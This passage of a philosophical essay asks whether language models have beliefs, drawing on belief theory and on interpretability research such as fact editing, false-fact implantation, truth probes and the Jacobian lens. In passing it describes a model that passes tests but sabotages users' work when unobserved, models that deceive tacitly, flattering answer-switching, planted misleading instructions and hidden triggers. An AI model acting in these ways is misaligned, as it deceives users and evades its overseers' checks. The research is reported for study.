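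Andi's case counts against the view that a belief is only a stored content. It doesn't affect Harding's view or Herrmann and Levinstein's, since both also require the network to use what it represents. All three would deny that the sentence in Andi's head is a belief, for much the same reason as Schwitzgebel. The balsa-wood aliens are a harder case for them, because the aliens have the dispositions without any inner representation.

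Juliet, a white philosophy professor, is one of Schwitzgebel's examples of in-between believing. She sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful, but at the beach she admires the white bathers most quickly and spontaneously. Schwitzgebel says she "kind of" finds all races equally beautiful. He thinks that once we have described how she reacts in different situations, there is nothing more to find out. Someone who thinks of beliefs as stored sentences would still wonder whether Juliet has stored the egalitarian sentence, its opposite, or both.

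Gendler might say that Juliet has an egalitarian belief and a conflicting alief. Schwitzgebel dislikes accounts that credit people with the attitudes they endorse regardless of how they act, because he thinks they flatter us.

Schwitzgebel's view makes belief a matter of degree in another way. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine. It is less clear that she believes there are fewer than 127, or that Shakespeare's estimate was too low. If beliefs were stored sentences, there would have to be a sharp line between those she had stored and those she could quickly work out. On his account, it gradually becomes less apt to say that she believes these things.

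The line between belief and desire can also blur. A nineteen-year-old with an expensive new pickup truck once said he could not afford a four-year university. We could say that he wanted the truck more than the degree, or that he believed it was more important, and we would predict nearly the same things about him either way. Where attitudes overlap like this, a researcher may find no fact that settles whether a network's state is a belief or a goal. The overlap is much smaller for a belief such as "the last bus has left", because someone can believe that while wishing it were false.

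### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Dennett and Schwitzgebel hold that a system can have beliefs even if none of its parts does. By contrast, *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then people have no beliefs at all.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that common sense is committed to *propositional modularity*, the idea that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content and able to cause things independently of the others. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He then hears that the butler spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train. If Clouseau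 concludes that the butler is lying, then according to common sense there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, ten true and six false. They coded each as sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property:

- Dogs have fur: 11000011 00001111
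- Cats have fur: 11001100 00001111
- Fish have fleas: 11110000 00111111

The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had 68 connection weights and five *biases*, which are fixed amounts added at the hidden and output units. Together, these 73 numbers stored whether each of the sixteen training propositions was true or false. The network also classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set.

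When the network classifies "dogs have fur" as true, many of these numbers affect the output, and the same numbers affect its outputs for the other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's stored information about cats' paws, for example, had played a role in a particular output. To illustrate this, they trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". In a memory made of separate sentences, one could point to the extra sentence, but these two networks differed in many small ways, none of which could be identified as the new belief.

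Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered the suggestion that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation in the four hidden units when the network receives that proposition. They objected that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. They also considered whether the belief could be the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They objected that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one can't be active while the others are idle.

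Another objection worried Ramsey and colleagues more. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the rest. The network might likewise store its propositions separately in some code that nobody had noticed. They admitted that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

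Other philosophers question whether common sense makes any claims about what is inside the head. Radu Bogdan denies that it assumes a definite architecture of the mind. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan argues that even if networks fail to vindicate everyday psychology, they do not show it to be false. Quantum physics also fails to vindicate our ordinary picture of solid objects, but it does not show that there are no tables and chairs.

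A dispositionalist can accept everything Ramsey and colleagues found and still attribute beliefs to a whole system. The Clouseau example is harder for her to handle. She might say that he relied on his belief about the hotel if he would not have suspected the butler without it. But if either of his two beliefs would have been enough on its own, he would have suspected the butler even without the one he actually used. To say which one he used, she seems to need to know something about his internal processes.

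### Finding and editing a fact

Language models are a good place to look for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. Meng and colleagues concluded from experiments in which they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome that stored facts correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), treats their work as proof that models store facts in particular modules rather than scattered across the network.

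Their editing method, called rank-one model editing, changes the weights in one layer. In simplified form, a table of weights W turns an incoming vector k, which stands for the Eiffel Tower, into an outgoing vector Wk that carries information about it. To make the layer return a new vector v* for the tower, an editor can replace W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

For any other incoming vector x, this changes the output by (v* − Wk) multiplied by (k · x) / (k · k). If x is at right angles to k, the output stays the same. But if k is (1, 0) and another subject's vector is (0.6, 0.8), that subject gets 60% of the change intended for the tower. The actual method reduces this spillover by adjusting for the vectors that the layer usually receives. Even with this adjustment, an edit can change one fact without affecting another only to the extent that their vectors are separable.

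Evidence about where facts are located is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models and found that the same two places were important in each, the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject's name and the upper layers where the answer appears. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) also found strong effects in early layers at the subject's last token for six languages.

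*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. It also cites a 2023 finding that the layer where tracing locates a fact is largely unrelated to the layer where editing works best. Tracing may therefore identify a stage at which the model looks up facts about any subject, without showing that the model stores this particular fact there.

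Editing provides a further test, because a change in belief should have consequences. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) asked whether changing one of a model's beliefs correctly changes the beliefs it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates such tests by giving the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports how three editing methods did on tests of this kind, after 100 separate edits to well-known subjects:

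| What the test asks, in the Prince example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Is Prince's mother still the same? | 60% | 50% | 22% |

The edits often failed to spread to related facts, and they also damaged facts they should have left alone. The scores of zero may not be entirely due to the edits, because a model might be poor at such chains of facts even without one. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) therefore compares edited models with the original model on the same chains. When the new fact was an early step in the chain, models that had learned it by ordinary fine-tuning answered only about 30% of the questions correctly. The proposed explanation is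 that fine-tuning trains a model to produce the new fact as an answer, but not to store it in a form that the next step can use. A method designed to fix this did better than the original model, so the failure seems to come from how researchers write facts into networks.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that an edit in a late layer can supply the new fact too late for the model to reason from it. Making the edit redundantly instead of once roughly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, but the edited models wrote less naturally and the edits were less specific.

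### Believing that cakes bake at 450 degrees

Researchers have had more success when they did not try to find the fact first. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, surgical edits to the weights, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the false fact, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, partly because the model otherwise tended to bring up the new fact where it was irrelevant.

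To test how widely the model applied each belief, researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Surgical edits did poorly on these tasks. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the false temperature, but when a second model argued against it, prompted models often gave it up, while the document-trained models usually kept it and argued back. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise found that models trained to accept facts from a prompt gave way under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about the fact.

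Document training worked less well for facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's "kind of" seems the right answer to whether this model believed the law.

These experiments weaken the argument of Ramsey and colleagues without refuting it. Training can give a model one new belief about cakes that it uses in many tasks. Researchers can also corrupt activations to test whether a fact played a part in a particular answer. Ramsey and colleagues had thought that question made no sense for a network like theirs. But the method that implants beliefs best can change weights throughout the network, and attempts to edit a small identified part often fail. Large networks may therefore have beliefs that have separate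 effects but are not stored in separate places.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) makes an argument close to that of Ramsey and colleagues. It claims that language models store associations between strings of words, so their beliefs cannot be isolated or updated one at a time, and their degrees of confidence attach to phrasings instead of propositions. The belief in an inverse cube law fits this description fairly well. The cake belief is harder to explain as confidence in a phrasing, since the model used it in oven code that looked nothing like the documents it had read.

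### Lewis Smith and the strong feature hypothesis

Some interpretability researchers have hoped to list all of a network's features and check the list for anything dangerous, which is more ambitious than looking for a known fact to edit. In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, criticised the assumption behind this hope, which he called the *strong feature hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, and that each direction stands for something a person could understand by looking at it alone. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

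One of Smith's objections is that a longer list of features can give less understanding. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This list would be more detailed but would not show how the network combines colours and shapes. Smith compares it to a Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this defeats the purpose of a number system.

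He also points out that some parts of a computation have a clear function but no obvious meaning. Programmers often use a counter to track how many times a step has run. If a network had something similar, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activated it would probably not work out what it was for. And when a feature is active for Arabic text, we can tell that the network has recognised Arabic, but not how.

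Smith's most general objection is that knowledge can be tacit, so a system can pursue a goal effectively without representing its reasons anywhere. His example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and chooses moves partly by searching through many possible continuations. Some part of the program must represent its final choice, but the reason for preferring that move may be spread over the whole search. Smith uses AlphaZero to illustrate the general point, and would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model.

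In a later review, he wrote that the essay's title should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong, not just that it could be. He thought the regress argument had probably always refuted the version in which every feature has a clear meaning. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

That objection is strong against anyone who thinks features explain understanding. Chalmers can avoid it, because he needs only some attitudes to show up in a network's activations and does not claim that features understand anything. Smith also distinguishes finding an example from ruling one out. A researcher who finds a feature for deception might learn something important, but if she finds none, the model may still deceive people, since its tendency to do so could be tacit.

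### Several ways to interpret the same behaviour

Even if researchers knew everything about a system's behaviour, more than one set of beliefs and desires might fit it. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since one is present whenever the other is. Davidson pointed out that what a person means and what he believes depend on each other. If a friend sees a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, a similar boat, he may have misidentified the boat or he may use "yawl" to mean "ketch".

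The objection to thought logging in *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* comes from this tradition. A simple case shows how beliefs and desires could trade off in a log. Suppose a software agent is looking for two lost bags' owners' shared suitcase, which is at either the north bus stop or the south one, and it can send someone to only one of them. It seems equally willing to choose either. Two logs could explain this:

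- The agent gives each stop a probability of 0.5 and values finding the suitcase at 10 in either place. Each choice is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- The agent gives the north stop 0.8 and the south stop 0.2, but values finding the suitcase there at 6.25 and 25. The choices are worth 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 and 0.2 × 25 = 5.

If the agent then gets evidence about where the suitcase is and updates its probabilities correctly, it should still choose the same stop under both logs. We could offer a person a cash bet on the suitcase's location, assuming she would value the money equally in either case, but a language model cannot take such a bet.

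Davidson thought some of this indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The choice between the two logs above is not harmless, because the agent strongly prefers one outcome according to the first log but not according to the second. Evidence from inside the network might help choose between them. If some internal state rises and falls with evidence about the suitcase's location, and its value is close to 0.8, that favours the second log. Several logs might still fit, as the conference abstract claims, but it gives no example.

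### The character as believer

If beliefs belong to a whole system, we still need to know what counts as the whole system. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed that we think of a chatbot's network as playing a character and apply words such as "believes" to the character.

They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The character claimed to have an object in mind all along, but the network may never have settled on one. A newer model that reasons in writing before it replies could record its choice in that reasoning, which would make the character's claim true of the system too.

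This proposal fits the letter from the sailor of 1400, since the network does not share the sailor's view of the sun. The inside of the network still matters, because the network probably needs some internal record of the sailor's beliefs to keep him consistent. The sailor would then be the believer, but a feature might still carry the content of his belief. Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a chatbot that is only playing a character who wants to survive could still do real damage if it had access to tools such as email.

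### A lookup table and a hidden aim

If belief depends only on how a system behaves, it seems a sufficiently large lookup table could have beliefs. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by finding the conversation so far and reading out the next line. Even if a user had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of twenty turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, so nobody could build such a machine. But it would converse as well as a person, and most people find it hard to accept that it would therefore believe as much as a person does.

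Schwitzgebel has a partial answer, because his profiles include feelings and private thoughts, and the table presumably has none. But he grants attitudes to balsa-wood aliens with the right inner lives, so he cannot object to the table just because of how it works inside. A follower of Dennett could reply that no real system can work like this, because anything of a manageable size that converses so well must have a far more efficient internal organisation. Anyone who gives this reply accepts that internal organisation matters, at least as a sign of whether something has beliefs.

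One could also require a believer to process information in roughly the right way, without requiring a separate part for each belief. Dennett has described how nature may produce flexible behaviour from a great deal of activity that makes no sense locally but contributes to some larger process. A network organised like that would differ greatly from a lookup table, but a search for one feature per belief would still fail.

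Looking only at the whole system also raises a practical worry. A model might behave well in every test but sabotage its users' work if it were sure nobody was checking. Dennett and Schwitzgebel can say that it has this aim, since it has the disposition, but a tester might never create the conditions that reveal it. Examining the model's internals could help even if the aim is just a disposition, much as a chemist can tell from a sugar cube's structure that it would dissolve in water without getting it wet.

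Slocum and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work for beliefs. In tasks such as writing oven code, their prompted models often acted as if they believed the false facts. But internally, the models represented those facts differently from things they had learned in ordinary training, and many gave the facts up under pressure. The oven code alone would have given little reason to expect this. A tacit aim, however, such as the chess program's tendency to bring out its queen, might leave no such sign that a probe could find.

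## Whether a feature's content can be stated in a sentence

Chalmers hopes to express a network's states as propositions, while sceptics about content doubt that any one "that"-clause will fit a feature better than the alternatives. Experiments can help decide between these views, because anyone who proposes a sentence for a feature has to predict when the feature will be active and what altering it will change.

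### A network that tracks an Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, built like a language model, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but almost every move it predicted was legal.

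Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used simple weighted sums got about a fifth of the squares wrong, but a more complex probe got fewer than 2% wrong. When they edited the activations so that this probe read a disc as the opposite colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position when checked against that board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no real game could reach, so the predictions did not come only from memorised games.

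Neel Nanda and colleagues found that part of the Othello network's activation is better described by whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent than by a statement such as "There is a black disc on E3", though that also seems a good description. With their labels, the board could be read almost perfectly from simple weighted sums of the activations. A black disc belongs to the player about to move on black's turn and to the opponent on white's. The network predicts moves for both sides, and the same rule applies to both, so it makes sense for it to record which player owns each disc rather than the disc's colour.

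Herrmann and Levinstein count the Othello board among the successes of probing, and suggest that researchers who know what they are looking for might be able to decode a model's beliefs as well. An experiment showed that the first sentence Li and colleagues tried as a statement of a feature's content was slightly wrong. But Othello is an unusually easy case because the board has only 64 squares and the rules determine what is on each of them, whereas ordinary text comes with no such list of facts.

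### Binding names to jobs

A list of active concepts does not make a proposition, as Chalmers's "kill humans" example shows. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" activates the same concepts as "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse". To represent either pair of propositions, a network needs a way to *bind* each person to the right job.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an early attempt to read such propositions from two language models, BART and T5. The texts described beakers of coloured liquid and what someone did with them. The researchers wrote each candidate proposition as a sentence about a beaker's contents and had the model encode it. They compared each encoding with the activations at the words that had introduced that beaker and chose the best match, since only one description of a beaker's contents could be true.

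Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, address binding directly. Their probes pick out names, jobs, countries and so on from the activations at each word. They then compare the words within a small part of the activation space where words that belong together have similar values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the values there are (0.9, 0.1) for "Greg", (0.8, 0.2) for "nurse" and (0.2, 0.8) for "physicist". Then

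Greg · nurse = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and Greg · physicist = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

The probe would return the proposition that Greg works as a nurse. It can link a person to a country in the same way.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences made from templates, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They continued to match the text when the model's answers did not, whether because of misleading instructions planted in the text, a hidden trigger trained into the model, or gender bias. If a text says that Laura is the physicist and the model answers "Greg", the probe can still read the correct pairing. This is good evidence that the probes read something the model has worked out from the text and not merely the answer it is about to give.

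However, the probes can return only propositions built from a fixed list of predicates, so they might return the closest one even for a state with no propositional content. Their success with new wordings makes this unlikely for names and jobs, but it provides little evidence about states such as the retired officer's eye for defensible ground, for which nobody has a list of predicates.

Reading one fact at a time from a network also doesn't show that it represents the whole situation anywhere. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B texts about objects going in and out of seven boxes. Probes on the final token could not reliably recover the contents of all the boxes. The accuracy of these probes can also overstate how much they recover. If a text puts three objects in each box, a probe that always reports "not in this box" is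 right about 18 of the 21 objects, or 86%. The Othello network seems to keep the whole board available, whereas a language model may leave facts about each box at different places in the text and collect only the ones it needs.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

A truth direction would tell researchers something more general, namely which of the sentences a model reads are true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for one without telling the probe which sentences were true. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each with both answers, and trained the probe to return a number for each answer. If p⁺ is the reading for "yes" and p⁻ the reading for "no", training minimised

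(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the readings add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Readings of 0.90 and 0.13 score 0.0009 + 0.0169 = 0.0178, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. But the formula includes no measure of truth, so a probe that tracked popular opinion or a consistent story could score just as well.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark instead used labelled sentences to find directions that separated true statements from false ones across different topics and sentence structures. They could also make a model treat false statements as true by altering its activations. Levinstein and Herrmann tested different truth probes, from work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, and found them unreliable on sentences containing "not".

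Later researchers disagreed about whether the earlier failures came from the probes or the models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama-2-7B, but they succeeded on four topics with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made little difference for the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attributed those failures to the models.

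The usual score in these tests, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets every pair backwards scores 0. Bao and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard for something that is supposed to represent truth. They found that stronger models do better on negation, but this doesn't show that those models have a direction whose content is simply "this is true".

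Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the answer also depends on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", classing nearly all the true ones as false. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both forms.

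A score close to 0 is more informative than a score of 0.5, because the probe must be tracking something. The early layers may register whether the city and the country go together. Paris and Australia do not, so the probe gives a low reading despite the "not" that makes the sentence true. The people who avoided sugar labelled "not sodium cyanide" seem to have reacted similarly. On this interpretation, the early direction resembles one of Gendler's aliefs because it is insensitive to negation, and something more like a proposition appears a few layers later.

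The later direction has limits too. Poulis and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on simple facts did badly. Even a probe trained on counting sentences with two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The model therefore carried some information about whether these sentences were true, but along a different direction. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

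These tests used models with 2 to 9 billion weights and examined only the last token of each prompt. Larger models may do better, and these models may represent truth in a form that a single weighted sum cannot detect. Even so, finding a "truth direction" in one layer with one kind of sentence does not show that it will work as a general lie detector.

### Typing errors and flattery

Misspelling a word in a sentence doesn't change the proposition the sentence expresses. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They tested ten models from four families. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but scores fell as the altered versions became less like ordinary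 text.

In most earlier tests, researchers trained a probe on one kind of sentence and tried it on another, so a failure might mean only that the probe had learned the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered sentences, so the decline in the probes' performance suggests that the model separates true from false less clearly when the wording is odd. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a set of exam questions, as on the simple statements. It remained when the team kept only the questions the model had answered correctly in their ordinary form, so ignorance of the answers does not explain it.

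Feng and colleagues found that their probes still worked in Spanish, but they tested facts that the text had just supplied, whereas Haller and colleagues tested facts that the model had to recall from training. A model may be able to represent that Laura is a physicist in any wording, yet be less able to retrieve where a chemical element sits in the periodic table when the question has typing errors.

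In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or about ethical conduct. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. This is a problem for the label "true", because a probe that accepts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is responding to what happens in a story.

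They also built a set of flattering lies. The model answered science questions on its own, then again for a user who claimed expertise and stated a different answer, and it sometimes switched to agree with the user. The other probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting these switches. In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instructions and counted as a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked obedience to the instructions should have scored near 1. The scores were again close to chance, which fits neither description.

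When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that some directions in models are general, some are specific to a subject, and many are in between. But the general direction may have no role of its own in the model. In Llama-8B, steering along most of the subject-specific directions made correct answers about 5% more likely on average, relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made them about 7% less likely.

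Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may just be a sum of the specific ones. If so, its content would be something like "true in fact, or true in the story, or honest in the circumstances", much like the frog's cell that might stand for "fly or bee". A researcher can always write such a sentence, but if the model uses only the specific directions, the sentence describes the researcher's probe better than it describes the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that binary truth probes seem to find signals that only partly reflect truth.

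### What Noor believes

A model that reads a novel has to keep track of what the characters believe, including what they believe falsely. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this with stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then replaces it with almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not, so she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

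Zhu and colleagues looked at *attention heads*, the small units that move information between tokens, in the model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Many heads carried enough information for a probe to tell whether "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" was true in the story. Most carried nothing useful about whether the character Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers let probes identify her belief with over 80% accuracy. They then steered these heads in a direction that marked a statement as believed by the character but false in the story. The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories with a false belief and fell from 95% to 85% on stories with a true belief. Steering in random directions had almost no effect.

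This result illustrates the difference between representing a belief and having one. The model can represent that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, but this doesn't show that the model believes it too. A probe that detected "contains oat milk" but not the part about Noor would lead to the mistaken conclusion that it does. The result also supports the view that the content is sentence-like, because one proposition sits inside another, as in "Jonah doubts that the pub is old". Camp pointed out that an ordinary map cannot nest propositions in this way.

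The label "Noor last saw oat milk in the pitcher" fits the direction nearly as well, because in these stories Noor believes whatever she last saw. Zhu and colleagues have some evidence against this label, because the same direction also affected the model's performance on a task where it had to infer a character's belief from her actions, without being told what she saw. But on that task, accuracy on false beliefs rose by 16 percentage points, from 22% to 38%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell by 18. That looks more like a general push towards answering that the character is mistaken than an improvement in identifying what she believes. A story in which Noor sees the swap but misreads the carton would better separate seeing from believing.

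### Longer lists and repeated training

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the content first and then looked for it. Sparse autoencoders reverse this order. They produce a list of directions, which someone then has to label. The labels depend partly on how long the list is. In the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for a narrower aspect of the city. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

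The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only around 30% of them were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

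The bus and weather directions from earlier show how two lists can describe the same activation equally well. The activation a = (3, 7, 4) was the sum of 5d for buses and 5e for weather. Another autoencoder might learn a single direction f that points halfway between them:

f = (d + e) / 1.72, so that a = 8.6f.

Both descriptions rebuild a exactly. One uses two features, "buses" at strength 5 and "weather" at strength 5, while the other uses one feature, f, at strength 8.6, which someone might label "buses running late in the snow". If training penalises total strength, the second description has the lower penalty, because its total is 8.6 instead of 10. An autoencoder trained on data in which buses and bad weather often appear together could therefore lower this penalty by learning f.

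The two labels still need not fit equally well in general. For a text about buses in fine weather, the activation might be 5d = (3, 4, 0), which the first list can rebuild but f alone cannot. A researcher could also remove f and check whether the model stopped mentioning only late buses or buses altogether. Some differences between lists may be harmless, while others lead to different predictions that an experiment can check. The instability is a serious problem for anyone who treats each feature on a single list as one of the model's thoughts. It is less of a problem for the claim that the model represents something about buses, if both lists support that claim.

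A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is also too easily turned into a sentence, such as "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge". The sentence adds nothing to the label unless being right or wrong about the text's subject helps explain what the model does next. Schroeter and colleagues placed the same condition on attributing content to bacteria.

Some content may not lie along one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two directions to describe. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so going two days forward from Monday is a turn of about 103 degrees, to Wednesday. The circle resembles a map in that each day's position fixes its distance from all the others. But the content of a point on it can still be stated in a sentence, such as "it is Wednesday". Ying and colleagues likewise found five directions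 at right angles to one another that each separated truth from falsehood well across all their subjects. A search for one direction per proposition could miss such cases even if the model represented the propositions well.

### What a model can put into words

Researchers might avoid inventing labels if they could read off words that the model was ready to output. Gurnee and colleagues pursue this idea in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

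Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. They measured how a slight change to the activation h at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers J. Multiplying h by J gives an estimate of its typical effect on the last layer. The model's own final step, W, then converts that into a probability for each token in its vocabulary:

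lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The averaging is meant to find what the model could output in a suitable context, not just what it is about to output.

When the model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these replacements produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

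The directions the lens finds account for only a small part of what a model computes. When Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model about a concept, these word directions could describe 6 to 7% of the variation in the resulting activation. Yet when they prompted the model to name something it had in mind and swapped the part these directions describe for the matching part of another concept, the new concept entered the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

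A further experiment shows what the model uses this smaller part for. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the terms of the lens. The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, and "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked how to say "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

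"The passage is in Spanish" seems a good statement of what the altered state represents, because the answers about authors and greetings all changed as they should if that proposition had changed. But the model kept writing in Spanish, so it must also have been using some other state to do so. The model may have two representations of the same fact, one that it can report and reason from and another that only guides its writing. The visitor on the glass walkway had a similar split between what she could say about the glass and what made her step back.

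The second state may still have propositional content, because someone may be able to express a state's content in words even if the model cannot. In another test, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines in the right places. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and altering the numbers there did not move the line breaks. But when asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the numbers appeared. In both cases, a researcher can easily state what the model had to keep track of, namely that the line is 46 characters long.

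Because the lens mostly returns single tokens rather than sentences, it is also possible to read a definite proposition into a token that doesn't express one. Gurnee and colleagues report that "panic" sometimes appeared in the lens when the model's output gave no sign of it. The token might mean that a person in the text is panicking or that the situation is urgent. It might instead reflect a readiness to write more frantically, which would not be a proposition. The researchers could assign a definite content to "Spanish" only because they traced its effects across several different questions, and they would have to do something similar for "panic".

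### A test that could decide between rival sentences

For any particular feature, the most useful experiment would test it on cases where the rival labels predict different readings. Suppose a researcher has found a direction that is high for "Paris is in France" and low for "Paris is in Japan", and she can think of four things it might stand for. Four statements are enough to tell them apart:

| Statement | It is true | The words go together | Most people believe it | The text accepts it |
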